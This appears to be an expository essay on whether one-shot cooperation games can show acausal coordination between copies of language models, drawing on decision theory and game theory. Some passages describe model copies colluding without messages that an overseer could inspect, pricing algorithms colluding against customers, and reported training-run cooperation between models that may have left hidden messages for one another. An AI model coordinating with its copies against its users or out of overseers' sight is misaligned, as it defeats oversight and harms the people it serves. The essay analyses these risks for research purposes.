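# Whether one-shot cooperation games can show acausal coordination in AI systems

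## One-shot games and the idea of acausal coordination

In a one-shot game, the players play once, without communicating and without any later dealings with one another. Economists and psychologists have long used such games to study cooperation between people, and researchers now also use them to study large language models, the AI systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a typical experiment, a model reads the rules, learns nothing about the other player, and picks one of two options. One option lowers the model's score and raises the other player's score by a larger amount.

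Models sometimes cooperate in one-shot games, and observers disagree about what this shows. The same answer could have several causes. The model may have picked up something like kindness from human writing, or it may have responded to a single word in the instructions. It may also have treated its own choice as evidence about what a similar system would choose in the same position, and cooperated because it does better when both cooperate than when both defect.

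Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that many different mechanisms can produce similar cooperative behaviour. They point to recent incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with one another during training runs, often reducing the individual instance's chance of completing its own task. Commentators often failed to distinguish models that value the success of others for its own sake from models that help others as a means to something else, and the public evidence would have made this hard. The incidents were also difficult to interpret because the models may have found places to leave messages for one another. A one-shot game removes the messages and the shared history, so there are fewer possible explanations for any cooperation.

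### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The worked examples below all use one version, the standard game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. The player's own points come first in each cell.

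| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the co-player cooperates, the player gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the co-player defects, the player gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 point either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the player needs to know only her own payoffs to reason this way. But the co-player can reason the same way, and if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have got by both cooperating.

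In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. After reading a draft of the report, John Nash replied that their choices did not make defection irrational in a game played only once.

Nash had a point, because repetition changes the incentives. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against a player who follows it in the standard game, steady cooperation brings 1 point in every round, while a defection brings 2 points immediately and nothing afterwards. If a point in the next round is worth a fraction γ of a point now, steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is at least 2 whenever γ is at least one half. So even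 a purely selfish player will cooperate if she values future points enough.

A single round removes that motive, since the co-player has no later turn to return a favour or punish a defection. Anonymity removes reputation as well, since nobody can connect the choice with the player and treat her better or worse for it. A player may still cooperate out of habit, or because she cares about the co-player's points. If she cares about them, the table does not fully describe what she wants.

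### Newcomb's problem and the twin

Another argument for cooperating doesn't depend on future rounds or on being observed. It is easiest to see in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed what she will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that she would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

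Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000, and agents who take both average $11,000.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the player faces a psychological twin, who reasons just as she does. Both know this, and they choose without any contact. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In the standard game, the twin's choice gives the player either 2 points or nothing, like Newcomb's opaque box, and she cannot affect that choice. Her own choice determines only whether she gives up a sure point, like the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. Whether she should cooperate depends on one's theory of rational choice,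 and three theories matter here.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose an act by what it would cause. The player's act causes nothing in the other room, so on this view the probability *p* that her twin cooperates is the same whichever act she considers. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and defecting has an expected payoff of 2*p*. CDT therefore recommends defecting for every value of *p*, even when the player is nearly certain that her twin will cooperate. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating here is auspicious, meaning it is a sign of a good outcome, but not efficacious, meaning it does nothing to bring one about.

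Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates as well as what it causes. Under EDT, the probability that the twin cooperates depends on which act the player is considering. Let *r* be the probability that the twin does the same as the player. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1, and defecting has an expected payoff of 2(1 − *r*). Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *r* is greater than three quarters. With a perfect twin, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0. So EDT recommends cooperating with a twin, though a slight resemblance between the players would not be enough.

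Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, is the view that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her in Newcomb's problem to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly. In the twin game, the players run the same procedure, so either both cooperate and get 1 each, or both defect and get 0. FDT therefore recommends cooperating. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also apply the argument to a twin who runs only a close approximation of the player's procedure. They acknowledge that a full statement of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work. Philosophers still dispute whether any of this gives the player a reason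 to cooperate, and Wolfgang Schwarz calls FDT's advice in the twin case "insane".

EDT and FDT agree about the twin game, so cooperation there cannot show which theory, if either, a player follows. They disagree about other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so EDT in its usual form recommends refraining. FDT and CDT both recommend smoking, since the lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision.

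Some versions of EDT avoid that result, which is one reason Soares and Levinstein prefer a case called XOR Blackmail. An honest and accurate predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: her house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites and she won't need a $1,000,000 repair, so under EDT she should pay. Under CDT and FDT she should keep the money, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. An experiment to distinguish EDT from FDT in a language model would need cases like this in addition to the twin game.

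### What counts as acausal coordination

Acausal coordination means choosing an act because one's choice is evidence about, or logically tied to, the choice of an agent one cannot causally influence. This definition covers both EDT and FDT players. It also covers what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, which means cooperating because equally rational players in the same position will reach the same answer. Hofstadter put a one-shot cooperation game to friends and colleagues in the 1980s. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers the case where the other players are exact copies of oneself, deciding in exactly the same circumstances. One still has no causal influence over them, but he finds defecting much less attractive when the correlation is this clear.

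The forum LessWrong defines acausal trade as an exchange in which two agents each work out what the other would like and provide it, so that both gain, though neither may have direct evidence that the other exists. A player in the twin game has much less to work out, because she already knows that her twin exists, what the twin's payoffs are and how the twin thinks.

"Because" is the most important word in the definition, and it is easy to overlook when the players are language models. If two models make the same choice, we still know very little about why. Two models that always defect will make the same choice, and so will two that always cooperate out of habit.

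The claim that a model knows its co-player will tend to choose as it does goes further. "Knows" here can simply mean that the prompt or training supplied this information and the model can use it. Such knowledge is not enough for acausal coordination, because a player who follows causal decision theory (CDT) in the twin game knows that her twin thinks as she does and still defects.

What acausal coordination requires is that the model cooperates *because* its choice and the co-player's choice go together. Normally this implies that the model would have defected if it had taken the co-player's choice to be independent of its own, with everything else unchanged. (A model that also had a strong enough concern for others would cooperate in both cases, which is one of the things that make the claim hard to test.)

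A model can cooperate for the right reason and still get a bad result. In a comment published with *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025), a commenter points out that a model with superrational leanings may expect other models to reason as it does, and models that reason differently could then exploit it. The commenter sees some evidence of this weakness in OpenAI's GPT-5. Mutual cooperation between different models would also require each to predict the other fairly well.

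### How a language model comes to play

A language model has no obvious stake in the points. As Perrault and Wilder note, experimenters cannot pay a model as they can a human subject, and often rely on its willingness to act as if the scenario's rewards were real. The model's choices depend first on its training. Developers first train it to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which includes textbook treatments of the prisoner's dilemma and many stories of people helping and cheating one another. They then change its behaviour further by training it on ratings of its answers and examples of the conduct they want. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has written a constitution that it treats as the final authority on how its models should behave. Its researchers report on the company's alignment blog that training on documents about the constitution, and on fictional stories about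 AIs that behave admirably, improves conduct in tests very different from the training material. A tendency to cooperate could therefore come from training material that doesn't mention games.

The experimenter gives the model the rules of the game in the prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, sets them out in ordinary prose. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until there is an answer. Some models write out a long chain of reasoning first, while others answer at once. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) cautions that a difference in cooperation between the two kinds may not be due to the reasoning, because they also differ in scale, training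 data, training on human feedback and safety tuning.

Because a model's answers are sampled at random, it can cooperate in one run and defect in the next on the same prompt. Its policy is the probability that it picks each action, given a prompt. Experimenters estimate the policy from the cooperation rate, the share of runs in which the model cooperates. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) took ten answers per decision from each of nine models. When the prompt did not mention similarity between the players, eight of the models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, mixed the two actions. A single cooperative answer from a model like GPT-4o may come from a policy that often defects.

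### Many agents, one model

Most people never meet an exact copy of themselves, so the twin game long seemed to be of interest only to philosophers. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that copying is normal for software, and that different people may well run copies of one agent to act on their behalf. Kundu and colleagues add that interacting agents already often run on the same family of models, partly because users want one of the few most capable. Agents that run on exactly the same model are copies in the sense that they share the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, but their prompts may still differ because each serves its own user.

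If two copies act for two users in something like the standard game, each user gets 1 point if the copies cooperate and nothing if they defect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists free-riding, exploitation and conflict among the likely results when agents with different goals each do what is individually rational. A readiness to cooperate with similar agents could prevent some of that, but this readiness could also harm people. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of firms that let algorithms set their prices. Customers want those algorithms to compete, and cooperation between them is collusion. Some proposals for keeping AI safe also depend on AI systems competing with each other. An overseer can look for collusion in the messages that agents exchange, but agents that coordinate acausally don't need to exchange any.

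Why a model cooperates also affects what it will do in other conditions. Perrault and Wilder give the example of an agent that helps its copy out of concern for their group. This agent should keep helping even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, whereas an agent that helps because copies share its goals should stop once their interests diverge. An agent that coordinates acausally would differ from both. It could keep cooperating with a copy that works for a rival if both gain from mutual cooperation and their choices stay correlated enough, but it would have no such reason to cooperate with a stranger whose choice was independent of its own.

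## Shared training as the source of correlation between copies

When two copies of a model both cooperate, the obvious explanation is that they had the same training. This explanation is compatible with acausal coordination. A player who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) cooperates with a twin only because their choices are correlated. That correlation must have a source, and for copies of a language model the source is their shared training.

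The copies share the same weights, so training gave them the same inclinations and is a common cause of their choices. One copy's choice can therefore be evidence about the other's without affecting it, just as the reading on one thermometer is evidence about the reading on another in the same room.

The real rival to acausal coordination is the narrower claim that training produced the cooperation directly, and that the connection between the two choices played no part in the model's decision. *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore 2006) explains some human behaviour in this way. Somewhat more than half of experimental subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore, an economist, thinks the most likely reason is that the presentation of the game triggers a social norm from everyday life, where people meet repeatedly and can punish defectors. He cites the anthropologist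 Jean Ensminger, who ran a game about contributing to a common fund among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the custom of village collections for projects such as a school. Two Orma players might both give generously because they grew up with this custom, without either considering what her own gift indicated about the other's. A language model could likewise have learned from human writing to cooperate in certain kinds of situations, and all its copies would have the same habit.

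So both explanations can involve the same training and resemblance between copies. They differ on whether the resemblance is a reason for the model's action.

### How strong the correlation must be

With a twin, a single number was enough: the probability that she does the same as the player. For players who are less alike, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general calculation with two conditional probabilities. Let *a* be the probability that the co-player cooperates given that the player cooperates, and *b* the probability that the co-player cooperates given that the player defects. In the standard game, cooperating has an expected payoff of *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1, and defecting has an expected payoff of 2*b*. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when 2(*a* − *b*) is greater than 1. Written out in full, the condition is:

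[P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect)] × 2 > 1

The difference in the brackets must exceed one half.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) derives an equivalent condition for a game with larger stakes. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other declines the $1,000. Lewis averages the probability that the players' choices match if one player takes the $1,000 and the probability that they match if she declines. EDT favours declining when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger. The threshold here is 0.5005, so a co-player who resembles her only slightly more than a stranger does would be enough. In the standard game, what a player gives up by cooperating is half of what the co-player can give her, so r is 0.5 and the formula gives the familiar threshold of three quarters.

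The payoffs can raise the threshold much higher. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) describes a Newcomb problem in which the opaque box holds at most $1,100 and the transparent one holds $1,000. The predictor's reliability must then exceed 0.9545 before EDT recommends leaving the $1,000. If cooperating in an experiment requires a comparable sacrifice, a model that follows EDT will defect even against a co-player it takes to be quite similar.

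Near-certainty that both players will choose alike is not enough either. Badici takes this point from the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, who imagined a player with independent grounds for predicting each choice. Suppose a model has learned that models of its kind defect in 99% of runs. It can be about 98% sure that it and its copy will match. But it should expect the copy to defect with 99% probability whether it cooperates or defects itself, so the difference between the conditional probabilities is zero. A high measured rate of agreement between two models therefore does not show the dependence that EDT needs.

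### What the model knows and what the experimenter knows

Because a language model's answers are random draws from its policy, the correlation between copies depends on what one already knows about that policy. Suppose a model is run twice on the same prompt and knows that its policy is to cooperate half the time. The software makes a separate random draw for each run, so the chance that the other run cooperates is 0.5 whether this run cooperates or defects. This run's choice is therefore no evidence about the other's, and EDT recommends defecting.

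Now suppose the model doesn't know its policy. It thinks it cooperates either 95% or 5% of the time, and considers these equally likely. If it cooperates, it should become 95% confident that it has the cooperative policy, because that policy leads to cooperation nineteen times as often as the other. The chance that the copy cooperates is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, which is 0.905. If it defects, the same reasoning gives 0.095. The difference is 0.81, which is above one half. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.81 and defecting 0.19, so EDT recommends cooperating.

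The results for some other beliefs are less obvious:

| What the model believes about its cooperation rate | Chance the copy cooperates if it cooperates | Chance the copy cooperates if it defects | Difference | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Defecting |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Defecting |
| 95% or 5%, equally likely | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.81 | Cooperating |
| Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Defecting |
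| 95%, with 99% confidence; otherwise 5% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 | Defecting |

In this game, the model must therefore assign high probability to its policy being close to always cooperating or always defecting, without being confident which. Complete ignorance of its own policy is not enough. If the model's probability distribution over its cooperation rate has mean *m* and variance *v*, the difference is *v* divided by *m*(1 − *m*). It reaches 1 only when the model assigns no probability to policies between the two extremes.

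By contrast, suppose an experimenter has run the prompt thousands of times and found that the model cooperates in 95% of runs. If she sorts the runs into pairs, both members will cooperate in about 90% of the pairs, as expected from independent draws. She sees no correlation, even if the model based its decision on a strong one. Oesterheld similarly argues in a footnote that it makes sense to speak of a correlation between decisions only if probabilities express someone's uncertainty. If we repeatedly watched two similar agents make the same decision, their choices would be uncorrelated in the record.

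The experimenter could recreate the model's uncertainty about itself by not knowing which model she is testing. Suppose half the models in an unlabelled pool cooperate 95% of the time and the other half 5%. If she repeatedly picked a model at random and ran it twice, the probability that one run cooperated would be 0.81 higher when the other cooperated than when it defected. Meulemans and colleagues have built a theory of embedded agents on a similar kind of uncertainty about oneself. Acausal coordination depends on the correlation the model believes in, so statistics on paired runs can neither confirm nor rule it out.

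Functional decision theory (FDT) is less sensitive to the random draws. A player who follows it may treat her policy, rather than her single answer, as the output of her decision procedure. If both copies cooperate with probability *q*, each expects to receive 2*q* points and give up *q*, for a net gain of *q*. The best policy is therefore to cooperate every time, even though the draws are independent for any value of *q*.

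### Screening off and the tickle defence

The examples above are cases of what philosophers call screening off. One fact screens off a second from a third if, once we know the first, the second gives us no further information about the third. A model's policy screens off its own choice from its copy's choice. The model's choice is evidence about the copy's only because it is evidence about the policy they share, so a model that already knows the policy learns nothing more about the copy from its own choice.

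The philosopher Ellery Eells used this idea in the 1980s to defend EDT against cases like the smoking lesion. A woman who notices her own desire to smoke, the "tickle" that gives the defence its name, already has whatever evidence smoking could give her about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. EDT would then recommend the same choice as causal decision theory (CDT).

Oesterheld gives a related argument using an example from Yudkowsky, in which a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum gives some protection, since 89% of carriers who chew it die of an abscess, against 99% of carriers who don't. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. Someone who decides by applying EDT to the published results chooses for a different reason, so she learns little about her genes from her choice. Oesterheld compares her to someone who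 sees a wet lawn and has no need to suppose that it rained, because she knows the sprinkler has been on.

The tickle defence helps EDT in the smoking and gum cases, but it can also remove EDT's reason to cooperate with a copy. The more certain a model is that it has the cooperative policy, the less evidential reason it has to cooperate. In the last row of the table, a model that can detect its own inclination is 99% sure that it has the cooperative policy. It would learn very little about its copy by cooperating, so EDT recommends defecting.

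The tickle defence probably weakens the evidential reason to cooperate with a copy without removing it, though how far depends on how much models know about their own policies. Once the smoker has noticed her desire, the rest of her deliberation has nothing to do with the lesion, but copies share the rest of their deliberation too. If a model notices that it is inclined to cooperate and then reasons its way to defecting, its copy has probably done the same, so the final choice is still evidence about the copy. It would stop being evidence only if the model already knew the result of everything the two runs share, leaving only the random draw, and a model can hardly know that while it is still deciding.

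Outside information can remove the reason to cooperate more thoroughly. Oesterheld imagines a twenty-player game in which cooperating gives every other player $2 and defecting gives the defector $5. A player is about to mail her decision to cooperate when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice is now almost no evidence of theirs. Stating the co-player's cooperation rate in the prompt puts a model in much the same position, so an experimenter should expect a model that straightforwardly follows EDT to defect even if the stated rate is high.

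Oesterheld doesn't think the player has to accept this. If she had committed beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker said, her commitment would have been evidence that similar players had made it too. Some decision theories, which he calls updateless, recommend always acting as you would have committed to act before getting the information. A model that acts this way might keep cooperating with a copy even if it knew how often the copy cooperates.

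He also argues that the correlation between copies differs in kind from the one in the gum case, where a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Copies choose alike because they run the same algorithm, which he regards as a logical connection that needs no common cause. Copies of a language model seem to be connected in both ways. Training caused the weights, and two runs with the same weights and prompt also carry out the same computation, apart from the random draws. Two different models that learned to cooperate from the same human texts have a common cause, but perhaps no common decision procedure. Under EDT, either connection can give a reason to cooperate, unless information available to the model screens it off. Under FDT, a shared cause without a shared procedure gives no such reason.

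### Lewis and Bermúdez on twins and predictors

So far the argument has assumed that a co-player can stand in for the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Lewis reached this conclusion by removing the parts of Newcomb's story he considered inessential. The player's choice must not affect whether she gets the million, but the prediction need not come first, and nobody has to make it. The million only has to depend on some process that could be used to predict her choice, such as putting a replica of her in the same predicament and seeing what it does. Lewis allows the replica to be made of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it can be a poor one. Another person in the same predicament is a poor replica, so each prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces a Newcomb problem.

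Two of Lewis's footnotes bear on language models. In one, he points out that if both players tend to choose at random, the theories no longer conflict and everyone should agree on defecting. This applies to a model that knows it cooperates half the time. In the other, he observes that players may be alike because they are irrational in the same ways. A trained quirk could therefore support an evidential argument just as well as shared good reasoning could, if the player doesn't already know what the quirk will make it do.

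Lewis himself would defect, however alike the players were. He thought their resemblance gave neither player a reason to give up a sure gain, and he took both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. His result means that a person's view of Newcomb's problem settles their view of the twin game, but it doesn't favour cooperation.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that the two problems cannot be the same. For the co-player to serve as a predictor, he argues, the player must be highly confident that they will choose alike. But then she can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and without those outcomes she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The forum essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* is open to this objection because it holds that fully rational players know that one cannot cooperate while the other defects, and so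 can choose only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Badici replies that Lewis did not need so much confidence, since in his game a reliability just above 0.5005 is enough. The sampling example supports Badici, because the model that takes its cooperation rate to be either 95% or 5% expects to mismatch its copy in 9.5% of cases. All four outcomes are possible, and EDT recommends cooperating even though defecting still dominates. Bermúdez's objection is stronger against perfect replicas whose choices involve no randomness.

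Bermúdez also argues that a prisoner's dilemma is strategic because each player's rational choice depends on the other's, while Newcomb's predictor is merely part of the environment. He says the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes and does not really choose. Badici answers that a predictor can do otherwise and presumably prefers to be right, which makes it enough of a player. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also sides with Lewis against Bermúdez. Little seems to depend on this dispute for copies of a language model. Both copies are players, and EDT's recommendation depends on the gap between the two conditional probabilities, whatever we call the problem.

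### Binmore's charge of fallacy

A more basic objection is that the whole argument from similarity is a mistake. In a review of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls the argument the Symmetry Fallacy and attributes it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) compares it to his mother asking, when he misbehaved, what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He silently answered that he was not everybody. If his behaviour had no effect on anyone else's, he saw no reason to care what would happen if it did. He believes that Kant and Spinoza made the same error.

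This is a good objection to one version of the argument. The premise that both players are rational implies at most that they will in fact make the same choice, not that if one cooperated, the other would have too. If rational players defect, each can be sure the other will choose the same way and still have no reason to cooperate.

EDT doesn't require the player to think that she affects anybody. Hofstadter anticipated the complaint that players can't affect each other when he argued for superrationality. He compares them, in a passage quoted by Oesterheld, to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it and can each expect the others to get the same result. Leslie (1991) goes further. He imagines an exact double in another part of the universe who must throw a stone if he himself throws one, and says that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw. He grants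 that this isn't true causation but thinks it is just as good for getting things done, and he complains that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points.

Binmore would presumably answer, as CDT holds, that only real effects matter to a rational player. He and the defenders of EDT disagree about what makes a choice rational, and calling the other side's view a fallacy doesn't settle that. What a language model actually does is a separate question, since a model could cooperate because of the correlation even if Binmore is right that doing so is irrational.

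### Spohn's dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposes an equilibrium concept, the dependency equilibrium, that allows the players' choices to depend on each other. In the standard concept, Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over what both players do, in which every act with positive probability has the highest expected payoff for the player, conditional on her performing it. If an act has probability zero, Spohn considers nearby distributions that give it a small probability and takes the limit.

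Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium of the standard game. Suppose there is a tiny chance that both players defect, and a far smaller chance that they make different choices. A player who finds herself defecting should then expect the other to defect too, so defecting has an expected payoff close to 0, while cooperating has one close to 1. But mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If a player who unexpectedly cooperates should still expect the other to defect, her expected payoff from cooperating is close to −1. Under Spohn's concept, cooperation can therefore be stable between players whose choices depend on each other, but it doesn't follow that they will cooperate.

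The beliefs in the sampling example are not an equilibrium in this sense, because they give defection a probability of one half although cooperating has the higher expected payoff. A model that held these beliefs and followed EDT would cooperate, and if it foresaw this, it could no longer think that it might well have the 5% policy. Reasoning about the correlation changes what the model should believe about itself, and so changes the correlation. Spohn uses limits for a similar reason, because once a player is certain to cooperate, the probability of the other player's choice given that she defects has no ordinary definition.

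Spohn's theory, a variant of CDT, allows for dependence that comes from causes the players shared before acting, such as the training that copies share. Oesterheld lists it among the theories that recommend both cooperating with copies and chewing the gum in the medical cases. Someone who rejects EDT because of those cases could therefore still accept an argument for cooperation based on the players' resemblance.

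### Broad and narrow senses of acausal coordination

Some participants in online discussions of decision theory think that following a shared idea is already acausal coordination. Many people hold an idea such as "vote, or democracy will suffer", and it guides them all in the same direction, though none of them needs to model the others. One version of the argument starts with two rocks with "cooperate" painted on them. It then moves by small steps to agents who always cooperate, agents with rules about when to cooperate, and agents whose rules take account of other agents' rules. There is no obvious step at which coordination begins.

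Others object that this covers things that do not reason at all. Two ants that behave alike are just similar physical systems, and most people who vote would do so regardless of the argument about like-minded voters. The critics propose testing whether the agent represented what would be true if it chose differently, and whether this affected its choice. Rocks fail this test, as does someone who votes purely out of habit.

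The broad sense makes the question about language models trivial. Training gives all copies the same habits, so any two copies that cooperate out of habit would count as coordinating acausally, and no experiment could show otherwise. The narrow sense leaves open whether the model cooperated because of the correlation. A model could do so without writing out an argument or knowing any decision theory, since the relevant computation could happen inside the network without appearing in the text.

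Training could also produce a case between the two. Suppose developers have a model play against its copies and reward it for the points it earns. It may learn to cooperate because the copies' choices were correlated during training and mutual cooperation earned more points than mutual defection. The correlation would then explain the model's habit of cooperating, even if the finished model doesn't represent correlation at all when it plays. If cooperating is only a habit, the model should continue to do it after learning that a new co-player's choice is independent of its own.

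## Which explanations predict the same cooperation rate

A model that cooperates in, say, 90% of its one-shot games may be following a trained habit or responding to the correlation between its choice and the other player's. At least five other explanations could produce the same rate, and the rate alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

High agreement between two players doesn't distinguish the explanations either. If two unrelated players each cooperate 90% of the time for their own reasons, both cooperate in 81% of games and both defect in 1%, so they make the same choice in 82% of games. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary something about the game and measure whether the cooperation rate changes.

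### Seven routes to cooperation

The most familiar explanation is concern for the other player's payoff. An altruist values each point the other player gets at some fraction of a point of her own. In the standard game, she gives up 1 point to give the other player 2, so she cooperates if that fraction is more than a half. A model could care about everyone in this way, or only about its own copies.

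A model may also follow a norm or play a persona without weighing the payoffs. Assistants learn to be agreeable in training, and a prompt can add a persona, though its effect is hard to guess from its name. In *More at Stake* (2026), a study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one when no payoff was above 1. At larger stakes, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona.

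Habits from repeated games are a third possibility. Much writing about the prisoner's dilemma concerns the repeated version, where cooperation benefits a player because the other player can punish a defection later. A model could carry the habit of cooperating into a single-round game.

Random mistakes are a poor explanation of a 90% cooperation rate. In quantal response equilibrium, a model of error that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose higher-payoff actions more often than lower-payoff ones, so errors alone should leave cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma below half. A systematic misreading of the payoff table could have a larger effect. An AI model that mistakenly considered only the two outcomes in which both players choose the same action would cooperate every time. Its choices would look the same as those of a player with a good reason to ignore the other two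 outcomes.

Some players cooperate because they expect others to. In the prisoner's dilemma, this expectation alone doesn't give a player a reason to cooperate, since a player who cares only about her own points gains by defecting against a cooperator. She must also have some other motive, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose a player loses half a point for every point of difference between the two payoffs. If she is sure that the other will cooperate, cooperating is worth 1 to her and defecting is worth 2 − 1.5, or 0.5. If she is sure that the other will defect, cooperating is worth −1 − 1.5, or −2.5, and defecting is worth 0. She cooperates only if she thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above five sixths.

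In team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, a player asks what "we" should do rather than what she should do individually. She finds the combination of actions that best serves the team's aim and does her part of it. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) sets this out as a pattern of inference that works only if it is common knowledge that every member identifies with the team, that they all want the same aim achieved, and that one combination achieves it best. In the prisoner's dilemma, a team that values its members' payoffs equally will choose mutual cooperation.

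Gold and Sugden distinguish team reasoning from ordinary altruism, and a game called Hi-Lo shows why. Two players each pick "high" or "low". Both get a large prize if both pick high, a small prize if both pick low, and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone picks high. Standard game theory doesn't favour high over low, because each is the best choice if the other player picks it too. Altruism doesn't change this, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every outcome. A team reasoner picks high because both picking high is best for the pair. But a player who thinks her co-player will match her choice also picks high, so Hi-Lo doesn't separate team reasoning from evidential reasoning.

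The seventh explanation is evidential reasoning. Unlike a team reasoner, an evidential reasoner doesn't have to identify with the co-player or share any aims with it, and may see it as a rival.

### Costs, benefits and rules of the same form

In some games, a player who cooperates loses C points and gives the other player B points, where B is larger than C. In the standard game, C is 1 and B is 2. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) calls these games additively decomposable, because each player's action changes both payoffs by fixed amounts, whatever the other player does.

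An altruist who gives weight *w* to the other's points loses C by cooperating and values the benefit at *w*B. She therefore cooperates if

*w*B > C.

An evidential reasoner might start from the thought that both players will defect, and then consider moving to cooperation. Let *s* be the probability, as she sees it, that the co-player makes the same move. Moving costs her C and brings her *s*B on average, so she cooperates if

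*s*B > C.

She gets the same rule if she starts from mutual cooperation, because defecting then saves her C and loses her *s*B on average. In the general EDT condition, *s* is the difference between the two conditional probabilities.

The two rules have the same form, so varying the costs and benefits cannot distinguish them. Suppose a model defects when B is 3 and cooperates when B is 5, with C fixed at 1. It could be an altruist with a *w* between one fifth and one third, or an evidential reasoner with an *s* in the same range.

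Misapplied reasoning about repeated games gives another rule of this form. Against the grim trigger strategy, steady cooperation is worth (B − C)/(1 − γ), where γ is again the weight of the next round, and defecting is worth B, so cooperation is better when γB > C. A model that reasoned this way in a one-shot game would respond to the payoffs just as an altruist or an evidential reasoner does.

By contrast, a team reasoner whose team aims for the highest total payoff would cooperate whenever the benefit B is even slightly larger than the cost C, because mutual cooperation then gives the highest total. A model with an unconditional norm of cooperation would also cooperate. A cooperation rate that stays high as B approaches C is therefore evidence against evidential reasoning, unless the model treats its choice and the co-player's as almost perfectly correlated.

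Changing the payoffs can distinguish altruism from evidential reasoning in games where cooperating does not have a fixed cost and a fixed benefit. In the standard game, an altruist with a *w* of 0.4 who expects the other player to defect values cooperating at −1 + 0.4 × 2, or −0.2. Defecting is worth 0, so she defects. If only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator changes, from 2 to 2.8, cooperating is worth −1 + 0.4 × 2.8, or 0.12. She then cooperates, because doing so would benefit the other player more.

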